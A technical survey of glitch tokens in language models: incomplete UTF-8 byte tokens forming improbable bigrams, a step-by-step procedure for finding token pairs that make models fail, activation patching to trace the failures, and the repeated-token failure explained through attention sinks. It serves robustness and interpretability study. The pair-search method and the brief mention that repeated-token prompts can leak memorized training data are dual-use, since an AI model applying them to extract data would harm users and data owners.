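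Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested how models assemble tokens into words, using a method called constituent-aware pooling. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations of all the tokens in a word with a single vector, such as their average, and ran the remaining layers on the shortened sequence. If the model already treats the tokens as a unit at that layer, pooling should have little effect on accuracy. The main task was to name a word from its definition, and they scored only the items the model had answered correctly without pooling.

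Averaging activations at the start of Llama 3 8B made the model lose 25% of those answers. The loss was about 6% when this was done a quarter of the way through the network, and about 2% at the end. This is consistent with words forming in the early layers. But keeping only the last token's activation instead of the average made the model lose 95% of its answers, even a quarter of the way through. Llama's later layers evidently need information that the last token's activation doesn't contain. Qwen 3B lost only 18% in the same test, so models seem to differ a lot.

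Pooling could also lower accuracy simply by giving the model unfamiliar vectors. To check this, Aljaafari and colleagues grouped random tokens instead of the pieces of words in three fine-tuned models. Accuracy fell by a further 8 to 55 percentage points, so the choice of tokens matters. However, when they repeated each pooled vector to keep the sequence at its original length, accuracy fell by 46 to 91 points compared with ordinary pooling. Because the results depend so much on how the positions are filled, the method gives only rough evidence about where words form.

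Unusual splits also occur outside experiments, because a typo usually changes a word's tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's best layer matched about 40% of words with added typos to the intended word, compared with over 80% of correctly spelled words split at random. But *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models tolerate many alternative tokenizations, so an unusual split alone does not make a pair a good candidate. Tokens that have no clear meaning without a neighbour are better candidates.

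### Tokens that cut through a character

Incomplete tokens fit this description. Most computer text uses the UTF-8 encoding, in which the first byte of a character determines how many bytes it takes. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, list the valid sequences, which look like this in outline (the byte values are hexadecimal):

| Length of character | First byte | Further bytes, usually 80 to BF |
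|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 00 to 7F | none |
| 2 bytes | C2 to DF | 1 |
| 3 bytes | E0 to EF | 2 |
| 4 bytes | F0 to F4 | 3 |

Firestone and colleagues give an example in which an OpenAI tokenizer splits the first letter of the Rigveda, अ (bytes E0 A4 85), into the tokens E0 A4 and 85, neither of which is a character by itself. They also prove that a model with any such token in its vocabulary can always produce invalid text, because nothing in the vocabulary forces the missing bytes to follow.

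Models learn which bytes belong together, but only late in training. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its perplexity settled after 2.1 billion tokens, but it needed 4.2 billion to learn to write valid UTF-8. Rare characters were harder than common ones.

*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee et al., 2024) suggests two reasons why incomplete tokens depend so heavily on their neighbours. Only tokens with the right missing bytes can stand next to them, so they appear in a narrow range of contexts. Their stray bytes are also ambiguous, because the same byte can be part of many unrelated characters.

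The paper's example is the string "サーミ能". The character ミ consists of the bytes E3 83 9F, and the tokenizer splits it after the second byte, so the model receives one token containing サー and the bytes E3 83, and another containing the byte 9F and 能.

The bytes suggest how these tokens got into the vocabulary. The Japanese words サービス ("service") and サーバー ("server") both begin with サー followed by E3 83. The Chinese word 功能 and the Japanese word 機能, which both mean "function", end with 9F followed by 能. In training text, the two tokens would usually have appeared in words like these, where the neighbouring tokens make the meaning clear. When the first token is followed directly by the second, E3 83 and 9F combine to form ミ, a character that appears in none of these words.

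### Building the suspect pairs

Jang and colleagues searched for such improbable bigrams as follows:

1. Sort the incomplete tokens by the bytes they lack. A token that stops partway through a character is a prefix, and a token that starts partway through one is a suffix. サー plus E3 83 is a prefix that lacks one byte, because E3 starts a three-byte character.
2. Pair each prefix with the suffixes that supply the right number of bytes. 9F plus 能 has one stray byte at the start, so it fits.
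3. Apply the same kind of decode-and-encode check that Land and Bartolo used on single tokens, and keep the pair only if the same two tokens come back. This removes byte sequences that form no valid character. It also removes pairs that the tokenizer would never produce, for example because a merge rule with higher priority assembles the middle character first.
4. Choose strings that mix scripts, such as Hebrew and Korean, because the training text is unlikely to have contained them.
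5. Rank the vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's embedding indicators and use only tokens from the better-trained half.

The first three steps greatly narrow the search. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 incomplete tokens, which form about 1.5 million ordered pairs, but only about 71,000 of these can occur in real input. That is roughly one in 230,000 of all the pairs in the vocabulary. For the other models, the number of possible pairs ranged from about 36,000 for Exaone 3.0 to 1.48 million for Command-R, whose vocabulary is about twice the size of Llama's.

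Mixed scripts are only a rough sign that a string is rare. The example string passes this filter even though ordinary Japanese sentences mix katakana such as サーミ with Chinese characters such as 能. Removing half of the vocabulary is a cautious way to exclude under-trained tokens, since strict tests usually confirm fewer than 1% of entries as under-trained.

### How often the pairs fail

Jang and colleagues built as many as 100 improbable bigrams for each of five models and tried each bigram in four prompts. One prompt asked the model to repeat the phrase exactly, two asked what it meant, and one presented it in a task about usernames. A phrase counted as a failure only if none of the four answers reproduced it correctly. This standard is much stricter than the one in *GlitchPatch*, where one failed task out of three is enough. The failure rate for any single prompt must therefore have been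 at least as high as the reported rate.

For comparison, they replaced both tokens in each pair with complete tokens that had almost the same rank in the embedding measure. If poor training caused the failures, these pairs should have failed about as often as the original pairs.

They also retested the original strings with a different split. They cut "サーミ能" into サー, ミ and 能, tokenized each part separately, and joined the resulting token IDs. The text stayed the same, but no token now contained only part of ミ. The new split is at a disadvantage because the tokenizer would never produce such a sequence and the model has more tokens to copy.

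| Model | Improbable bigrams | Matched complete tokens | Same text, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

In every model, the improbable bigrams failed far more often than the complete tokens. In Llama 3.1 the counts were 48 and 0, a difference that chance doesn't plausibly explain. Differences in training don't explain it well either, because the ranks match closely.

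The matched pairs still differ from the improbable ones. A complete token is often an ordinary piece of English or code, and copying two of those may be easier than copying a mixture of Cyrillic and Chinese. Splitting the same string into different tokens (an equivalent tokenization) avoids this problem. It cut failures by 90% in Llama 3.1 and removed nearly all of them in Mistral-Nemo. Since each original token is well trained, these failures come from representing the text with that particular pair, not from the text itself or poor training.

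In Exaone, half of the strings failed even without incomplete tokens, and 20% of the complete pairs failed too, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the strings themselves.

Command-R got slightly worse with the new split, and it is unclear why. All 100 test strings for Command-R contained Hebrew characters, and 81 combined Hebrew with Korean. Jang and colleagues therefore built all 38 Hebrew and Korean pairs they could find in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Llama failed on 32 with the normal tokenization and on 20 with the new split, so the new split helped with these scripts too. They conclude that the combination of languages did not cause Command-R's unusual result, and suggest that Command-R's large vocabulary may have affected how it learned its tokens.

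The Llama test is inconclusive. The failure rate after the new split, 20 in 38, is still about ten times the 5% in the main experiment, so these strings are hard for Llama whichever way the tokenizer splits them. Llama also has no Hebrew tokens in the better-trained half of its vocabulary, so the 38 pairs must include tokens that the main experiment would have excluded. Poor training of those tokens may account for some of the remaining failures.

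### Where the process might break down

Jang and colleagues measured only whether the models could reproduce a phrase. They did not look at internal activations, so their results don't show whether unusual activations were behind the wrong outputs. They sometimes saw a model confidently explain a phrase that probably has no meaning, but they couldn't score these answers systematically because the phrases covered too many languages and the models often made mistakes about ordinary words in the less common languages.

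A model could fail when it processes the two tokens or when it generates them. Perhaps the early layers never form a usable representation of the middle character, much as Llama 2 fails to join "err" and "or". Or perhaps the model represents the text correctly but gives too little probability to the second token after the first, because it has rarely seen them together. Splitting the text differently changes both the input and the output, because the model can then also copy whole characters in its answer. Moon and colleagues' finding that models learn to write valid UTF-8 late makes the second explanation plausible, but their experiment did not involve improbable bigrams.

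Jang and colleagues also didn't test the incomplete tokens with familiar neighbours. If サー plus E3 83 works when the next token completes the word for "service", the unfamiliar neighbour causes the failures. If it often fails there too, incomplete tokens are hard to copy regardless of their neighbours. The comparison with complete tokens can't separate these possibilities because it changes both tokens in the pair.

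### Newer models and longer combinations

Jang and colleagues presented their work in November 2025, but all five models they tested date from 2024. The evidence about pairs is less direct for 2026 models. GlitchPatch, the repair method that Tang and colleagues propose, replaces a glitch token with smaller tokens that each pass all three tests. Its success rate on Qwen3.8-27B drops by 5.77 percentage points when it ignores how adjacent tokens behave together. This suggests that pairs of normal tokens can still fail together in a current model, although these pairs don't necessarily contain incomplete tokens.

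Tang and colleagues' full test of each vocabulary can't fill this gap. For an incomplete token, the target was the part of its bytes that decodes to text, or the individual bytes if none do, so the test can't show how the token behaves next to another token that completes the character.

Rerunning the search on a new model takes little compute, but the model's vocabulary must contain incomplete tokens, which some newer tokenizers avoid by respecting character boundaries. The first four steps need only the tokenizer, and only the ranking by embeddings needs the model's weights. Testing all of Llama 3.1's 71,000 possible pairs would take 284,000 prompts, or about five minutes at 1,000 prompts per second, so developers don't need to limit the test to mixed scripts or a sample of 100. A full test would also measure the share of all possible pairs that fail. The 48% figure doesn't measure this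 because it comes from pairs chosen to be unlikely. Each vocabulary needs its own search, since a pair that exists in one tokenizer may split differently in another.

Pairs of complete tokens lack this structure, but Busigin and Pinter's results suggest a way to rank them. They found a direction in the early activations that separates successful splits from failed ones. In Llama 2 7B, this direction ranked a successful split above a failed one about 94% of the time for isolated words, and a version fitted to ordinary sentences reached 97%. A developer could run candidate pairs through the first three layers and fully test only those with the worst scores.

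These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. They also used only English words that exist as single tokens, because they needed the unsplit word for comparison. An improbable bigram usually has no single-token version, but the same text split between characters could serve as the reference instead, at least in models like Mistral-Nemo that handle the new split well.

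Longer combinations can also fail. A four-byte character such as an emoji can be split across three tokens, and the middle one may then contain only stray bytes and depend on both neighbours. A developer can search for such triples without testing every one, because canonical tokenization depends only on adjacent pairs. They can join two allowed pairs that share a middle token, then check that the bytes form valid characters.

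Busigin and Pinter also studied words in up to six pieces. The model had assembled two-piece words by its third layer and six-piece words by its seventh. The pieces between the first and last pass along information about the first, and disturbing them all at once did more damage than disturbing each separately did in total, about 1.6 times as much in five-piece words. Evidently, when one piece fails, the others can partly compensate, so a test that changes one token at a time may underestimate how much the combination matters.

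## Tracing a failing sequence to the activations that cause it

Once a developer has found a failing token or pair, they can look for the activations that cause the failure using two runs of the model on nearly the same input, one that fails and one that works. The developer compares the runs layer by layer to find where they diverge, then copies activations from one run to the other to test which ones cause the failure. They then repeat the test on sequences that weren't used in the search.

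### Building the pair

Comparing two inputs can only reveal what differs between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with the same prompt in Italian locates the parts that store the language.

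Glitch tokens also need a closely matched control. If the suspect token is a piece of Thai spam and the control is a common English noun, the runs differ in language and topic as well as in how well the model learned the token, and the comparison may mostly find activations that respond to Thai. Using the same text split into different tokens as the control avoids this problem, though it shifts the positions of later tokens.

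Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) avoided such shifts in token position in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, a study of code whose comments or names contradict what it does. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs that differed in only one or two places (for example, "even" became "odd"). They made sure that each of the four models they tested used the same number of tokens for all three programs in a set, so every later token kept its position.

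Token positions can't be matched one to one when one token becomes three. It is probably best to compare the single token with the last of the three pieces, where the model assembles the word, and to line up the rest of the text from the end. Splitting a well-learned word of similar length the same way shows how much difference the split makes by itself.

### Finding where the runs part

The next step is to record, at every layer, the norm of the residual-stream vector at the suspect position and the attention from later positions to it. If the word is split into several tokens, the attention to those tokens must be summed. Comparing each value with those of a few hundred ordinary tokens gives a $z$-score for both measurements at every layer.

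Where to look depends on the kind of fault. An under-trained token may already have an unusual embedding, so the runs can differ before the first layer. In an improbable bigram, both embeddings can be ordinary, and the first unusual value should then appear in a layer that combines the two tokens. Two splits of the same text start out with different activations that should converge, as those for "po" + "or" and "poor" did in Busigin and Pinter's experiment. The layer to find is then the one where normal words converge but the suspect word doesn't.

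Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, made measurements of this kind on whole vocabularies. They asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and classed the 6,425 it got wrong as glitch tokens. During the model's first pass over the prompt, they recorded attention weights and MLP values for these and for an equal number of normal tokens. The MLP values were the "gate", which is the output of the curve $g$, and the "data", which is the second projection that the model multiplies by the gate.

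In Llama 2, the attention weights for normal tokens mostly fell in a low range with a smooth distribution, while those for glitch tokens were scattered. In the examples from Qwen-7B-Chat, the weights were mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, typical weights were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the MLP values to two dimensions, normal tokens formed a dense cluster and glitch tokens spread widely around it. In Llama 2, the two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, close to the output.

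For each of five models (the three above plus Gemma 2B and Yi-6B), they also trained a classifier to separate the groups, using a random 10% of the vocabulary and compressing each token's activations to 75 numbers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.42 in Gemma to 0.61 in Llama 2. The Llama 2 score is well above the 0.33 that flagging every token would get. But the published scores imply that about half of the tokens flagged in Llama 2, and more than two-thirds in Gemma, were normal.

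GlitchProber's headline precision of 100% comes from a final step. The program asks the model to repeat each flagged token and drops those it repeats correctly. The same test defines a glitch token, so the precision could hardly be anything else. This step can't recover the tokens that the classifier missed, which were between 31% and 40% of the glitch tokens in each model. (The average F1 with this step is 0.86 in the abstract but 0.78 in the main comparison.)

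### Why a difference is not yet a cause

Even a perfect classifier would not show that these activations cause the failures. According to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), classifiers trained on activations reveal what information is present, but the model may not use that information.

GlitchProber's measurements have at least two other possible explanations. Glitch tokens may more often be code fragments or pieces of less common languages, and a random sample of normal tokens doesn't control for that. The late layers also prepare the answer, so their activations will differ depending on whether the model is about to write the right word or the wrong one, whatever caused the mistake. GlitchProber's repair method is better evidence about cause than the classifier because it changes the MLP values directly.

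Differences between two runs also tend to grow with depth when nothing is wrong. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens in film reviews with the token whose embedding was most similar, and gave both versions to a BERT model trained to classify them as positive or negative. They tracked the five least disruptive replacements in each of 500 reviews. The average distance between the two versions increased with depth and fell only in the last of the twelve layers. Almost any change to the input can therefore be expected to produce a large gap in late layers, so the first layer with an unusual gap is a better place to look for the cause than the layer with the largest gap.

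Conti and colleagues also found that replacing a rare token moved the embedding further than replacing a common one. Replacing punctuation marks and numbers moved it least. They attribute this to common tokens being more likely to have close neighbours with similar meanings. An unusually large shift may therefore just mean that a token is rare, so rare tokens should be compared with other rare tokens. However, the pattern comes from a single BERT model and may not extend to tokens that received very little training. In GPT-J, many of these tokens cluster near the centroid of the token embeddings, so the nearest replacement for one of them could be very close.

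### Large shifts with small effects

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in their last token and saved the activation at that token after the first layer of each run. They then mixed the two activations, $A$ and $B$, in 50 steps, inserted each mixture into the first run, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved:

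$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A)) \rVert$$

Here $F$ stands for the rest of the network, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 (all $A$) to 1 (all $B$).

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". In Qwen2-0.5B the output hardly moved at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly moved again. For two prompts with similar endings, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, within which small changes have little effect, and that crossing a border between two regions changes the output sharply. (Others call the flat stretches activation plateaus.)

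A randomly initialized model showed no such regions. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models of the Qwen2 and OLMo families. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Inserting the mixtures after the seventh layer made the jumps smoother.

An activation nine standard deviations from normal can therefore leave the output unchanged if it stays inside the region, while a much smaller deviation near a border can ruin it. Correcting one activation may also have no visible effect because it moves the state only halfway to the border. Mixing the failing and working activations in steps would show this, whereas a single replacement tests only the end point. Janiak and colleagues used ordinary English prompts, so it is still unknown whether glitch tokens tend to lie near borders.

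### Patching and ablating the suspects

Activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter used on split words, directly tests whether a suspected activation causes the failure. The developer overwrites that activation in the failing run with the one saved from the working run and lets the remaining layers continue as usual. If the output recovers, the copied activation contained information that the failing run lacked.

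Here is an invented case. Suppose "zorvex" is a glitch token, and the model handles the word well when the developer forces the split "zor" + "vex". The prompt asks for the word's first letter. With the split the model answers "z", but with the single token it answers "d". The score is the logit for "z" minus the logit for "d", and all the numbers are made up:

| Run | Logit "z" | Logit "d" | Difference | Share restored |
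|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working run (split word) | 11.0 | 7.0 | +4.0 | 100% |
| Failing run (single token) | 7.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 | 0% |
| Failing run with the working run's layer 3 MLP output at the word | 10.5 | 8.0 | +2.5 | 75% |
| Failing run with the working run's layer 3 attention output at the word | 7.1 | 8.8 | −1.7 | 5% |
| Failing run with the layer 3 MLP output of an unrelated word | 7.2 | 8.6 | −1.4 | 10% |
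| Failing run with the layer 20 MLP output set to zero | 6.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 50% |

The share restored compares the patched score with the two original ones. For the layer 3 MLP it is

$$\frac{m_{patched} - m_{failing}}{m_{working} - m_{failing}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2.0)}{4.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{4.5}{6.0} = 75\%$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the result can be below 0% or above 100%, because a patch can push the model the wrong way or overshoot the working run.

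The last row of the table is a false success. The score rose only because the logit for "d" fell much further than the logit for "z", the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case because a failing run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, and anything that damages the model indiscriminately will lower it. They still trust the difference between logits more than other measures, but advise checking the two logits separately.

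The share restored by the same patch would be different if measured with probabilities. If "z" and "d" were the only possible answers, the probability of "z" would be 12% in the failing run, 98% in the working run and 92% after the layer 3 MLP patch, so the share restored would be 93%, compared with 75% by logit difference. The choice of measure can also affect which part of the text seems to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two measures on factual questions in GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of the subject's name appeared more important by probability than by logit difference.

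A restored share of 75% doesn't prove that the layer 3 MLP is faulty. Its output in the working run also depends on the earlier layers of that run, and in the failing run it may be processing a bad embedding correctly. Path patching can help because it changes only what one component passes to one other component.

The same problem is worse in late layers. Copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always restores 100%, because it copies the answer. Abdelsalam and colleagues traced how information travels to the end of the prompt when a model predicts a program's output. Patches had the most effect at the changed word or symbol in early layers, at a few tokens in between in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. A high score at the end of the prompt in layer 28 therefore mostly shows that the information has reached that position.

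Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before patching single components. A full sweep of the residual stream for a 12-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 384 runs, which is practical if the model is open.

### Patching in both directions

Copying from the working run into the failing run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the output. Copying from the failing run into the working run tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two can disagree, and how they disagree depends on how the model combines its components:

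| What the right answer requires | Repair one part of the failing run | Corrupt one part of the working run |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | No recovery | Output breaks |
| Either part | Output recovers | No damage |

Patching in only one direction can miss part of a circuit that responds to a token pair. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If the model is run on two random words instead, restoring only the head's output or only the embedding of "Peace" does nothing, because the neuron needs both. A developer who patched only in this direction would find the neuron but miss the head.

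In the "zorvex" example, suppose that copying the failing run's layer 3 MLP output into the working run lowers the score from +4.0 to +0.4. This 3.6-point drop is 60% of the six-point gap between the runs, so the layer 3 MLP output affects the score whichever run it is copied into.

Disabling a component can understate its effect because other components compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. At that rate, a component that adds 2 points to the score would appear to add only 0.6. Some attention heads consistently lower performance, so removing one improves the score even if that head has nothing to do with the glitch. Removing the same head on ordinary tokens shows whether the improvement is specific to the failing tokens.

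Ablation is useful when no working version of the input exists. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Mean ablation is usually better because zero is an arbitrary value and may itself be unusual for that activation. Averaging over matched normal tokens is better still, since it tests how the model would behave if the activation resembled that of a comparable token. Ablation is less specific than patching because it removes everything the activation encodes.

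When a developer tries hundreds of patches, the highest score may be partly due to luck. The developer might therefore choose the site using twenty failing tokens and measure its effect on twenty others. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends trying new families of prompts, combining patching with ablation, and patching in unrelated states as a control. In the "zorvex" table, patching in an unrelated word's MLP output restored 10%, so most of the 75% depends on information about "zorvex" itself.

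### Patches that create states the model never reaches

A patch can also produce the right answer artificially, by putting the model in a state outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can easily happen when a patch replaces only part of an activation. If a model's normal states for some input fill a circle of radius 5 around the origin, the points (5, 0) and (0, 5) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, about 7.1 from the centre. They prove that, with enough patches, some results will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes.

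Three common ways of changing activations also produced such states in practice. Copying a whole vector is safer because the model did produce that vector, though perhaps never alongside these neighbouring activations.

Some of these unnatural states do no harm. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps the extra part $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the computation continues as before. Other states activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If this pathway happens to give the expected answer, the patch seems to show that the model normally relies on it.

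*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that one group showed patching part of an activation can succeed through a dormant pathway, and that another group questioned how often this happens. It also cites a finding that patching estimates include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. This is another reason to choose the closest possible control.

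*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, includes a practical check. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's activations in normal runs and measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the library flags activations with $D$ above 2. If a flagged patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference, the library labels it as potentially spurious. Anyone applying the bare formula to a long vector should set the cutoff from held-out normal runs, because an ordinary vector of 4,096 normally distributed values typically has a $D$ of about 64.

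This check is less reliable for glitch tokens because the failing state may itself lie far from normal. Copying that state into the working run would then produce a large $D$ and a large effect, and the library would flag the patch as suspicious even if the state were a genuine cause. For patches from the failing run into the working run, it makes more sense to compare the copied state with those that other failing tokens produce naturally.

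### Reading the activations through a sparse autoencoder

Raw activations are hard to interpret, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation as a small number of active features. Another language model usually labels each feature based on texts that activate it. The labels of the features that are active on a failing sequence may not explain why it fails.

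Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) give several reasons for caution in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They examined publicly available sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 features. Many features behaved as their labels described. For example, one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

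A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature did affect the output, but its label was wrong, since it evidently represents the token "coff". Someone tracing a failure on a word that starts with "coff" could easily conclude from the label that the model had confused the word with a drink.

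Labels were also unreliable for telling similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label. The intended feature responded most strongly to only two of the five lists. One of the other three features, labelled for drinks such as wine and coffee, did not respond to "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison".

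Some features are active almost everywhere. One with a label about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens, so finding it on a glitch token would mean nothing. An activation is informative only if the feature is much less active on matched controls. The developer therefore needs to know how often each feature is active in ordinary text.

Other features respond far more strongly to the marker at the start of a text than to any word. A layer 1 feature labelled "occurrences of the word 'this'" reached 245 on that marker, and a layer 20 feature about weight loss reached 100.5. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so these cases don't show how common such features are, but they are a good reason to exclude the first position from a comparison. A start-marker feature that activates mid-text is more interesting, especially in a long repetition.

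## Why long repetitions make a model lose its task

When asked to repeat a word many times, some language models eventually stop and write unrelated text. The word can be as common as "the", so testing tokens one at a time or in pairs wouldn't reveal the fault. Researchers first described the failure in 2023. It is a security concern because the unrelated text has sometimes included memorized training data.

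In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to how a model handles the first token of a text. After enough copies of a word, the model processes the latest copy as if it were the first token, with nothing before it.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Because an attention head has to put its weight somewhere, much of it goes to the attention sink, which in most models is the first token. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B falls on the start marker, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

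The first few tokens usually carry little meaning, but the model depends on them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude when a program saves memory by discarding the oldest tokens, including the first few. Keeping just four of those first tokens prevents the jump.

Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, a few extremely large values in a token's residual-stream vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add them to a few dimensions of the first token's vector. The middle layers hardly change those dimensions, so the values persist until a layer near the end cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026)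 also found that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer. In Llama 2 7B, they come from the MLP in the second of 32 layers.

Almost any token develops massive activations when it is in the first position. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in that position in seven models, and at least 98.4% of entries developed them in each model. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, so they were probably under-trained.

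Normalization connects the large values to the sink. Suppose a vector has 4,096 values, two of which are 1,000 while the rest are around 1. The root mean square is about 22, so RMSNorm turns the two large values into about 45 and the others into about 0.05. A different first token, with different small values, would be almost the same after this step. Attention heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from any first token, and they can learn to give it a high score. Models can also form sinks in other ways, since the sinks remained when Sun and colleagues removed most of the massive activations by changing the normalization.

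### What sinks do for the model

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent too much mixing. Every attention layer mixes information from different tokens, and in a deep model this can make the tokens' vectors so similar that later layers can't tell them apart. A head can avoid adding to the mixing by attending to a token from which it reads only a very small vector. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The vector it reads from the start marker is the smallest in the sentence, so attending to it has almost no effect.

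They also changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. This fits their account, but a prompt without the marker is probably unusual for Gemma, and that alone could make its activations less stable.

Sun and colleagues think that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when only the nearby words matter. To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss:

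| Positions counted | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |

When training left out the early positions, most of the sinks disappeared but the largest activations grew tenfold, which is further evidence that sinks and massive activations can occur separately. Perplexity stayed the same.

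These results are hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that models need sinks to learn from long contexts. The models trained only on later positions always had at least a thousand tokens of context, and they learned with few sinks. The claim could still hold for tasks that depend on a long document, because perplexity on samples of web text might not reflect damage to those tasks.

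In both accounts, a sink lets a head do very little when it has nothing to contribute. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that sinks nearly vanish in models whose heads have a built-in switch for this purpose. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes another interpretation, in which the model uses the sink to store information for later. Both interpretations predict the same attention pattern, so attention weights alone can't distinguish between them.

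### How the model recognises the first token

The repeated-token failure depends more on how the model places attention sinks than on what the sinks do. Llama models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which doesn't directly provide a token's absolute position, so they must detect the first token another way.

Yona and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 relies on the first token having no earlier tokens to attend to. In the first layer, heads give a token a low score for attending to itself and higher scores for attending to others. At the twentieth position, most of the weight therefore goes to the 19 earlier tokens. The first token has only its own score, and the softmax of a single score is always 1, however low it is, so all of the weight stays on that token.

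The attention output at the first position therefore comes from one token's vector, while the output at later positions mixes the vectors of several tokens. Because of this difference, a flat boundary can separate first tokens from later ones after the first attention layer. Yona and colleagues found a single neuron in the first MLP that separates them perfectly.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this idea in five models. In ordinary text without a start marker, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. They counted a head as using this token as a sink if it gave the token more than 30% of its attention on average. The share of such heads rose from less than 1% to between 47% and 84% in four of the models, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B v0.3. Applying the intervention to only the first three layers produced at least 90%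 of the full effect. Giving the first token a false position in RoPE did not substantially weaken its sink in any of the models.

The start marker itself also has an effect. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to the sixteenth position in the three models that use one, a sink formed there too. In Mistral, about 98% of heads use the first token as a sink when it is the start marker, but only 3% do when it is an ordinary word. This heavy dependence on the marker probably explains why forcing a word to attend to itself had less effect in Mistral.

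### From the mark to a very large vector

In the second layer of LLaMA-2, two neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's vector. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons. To find them, they ranked neurons by how much each adds at the start marker, then checked the top candidates by ablation.

The values can get so large because the MLP multiplies two projections of its input. If the mark makes both projections ten times as large, their product becomes a hundred times as large. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, showed that much of this growth depends on a single dimension of the MLP's input. If that dimension has a large value $x$, the output is approximately

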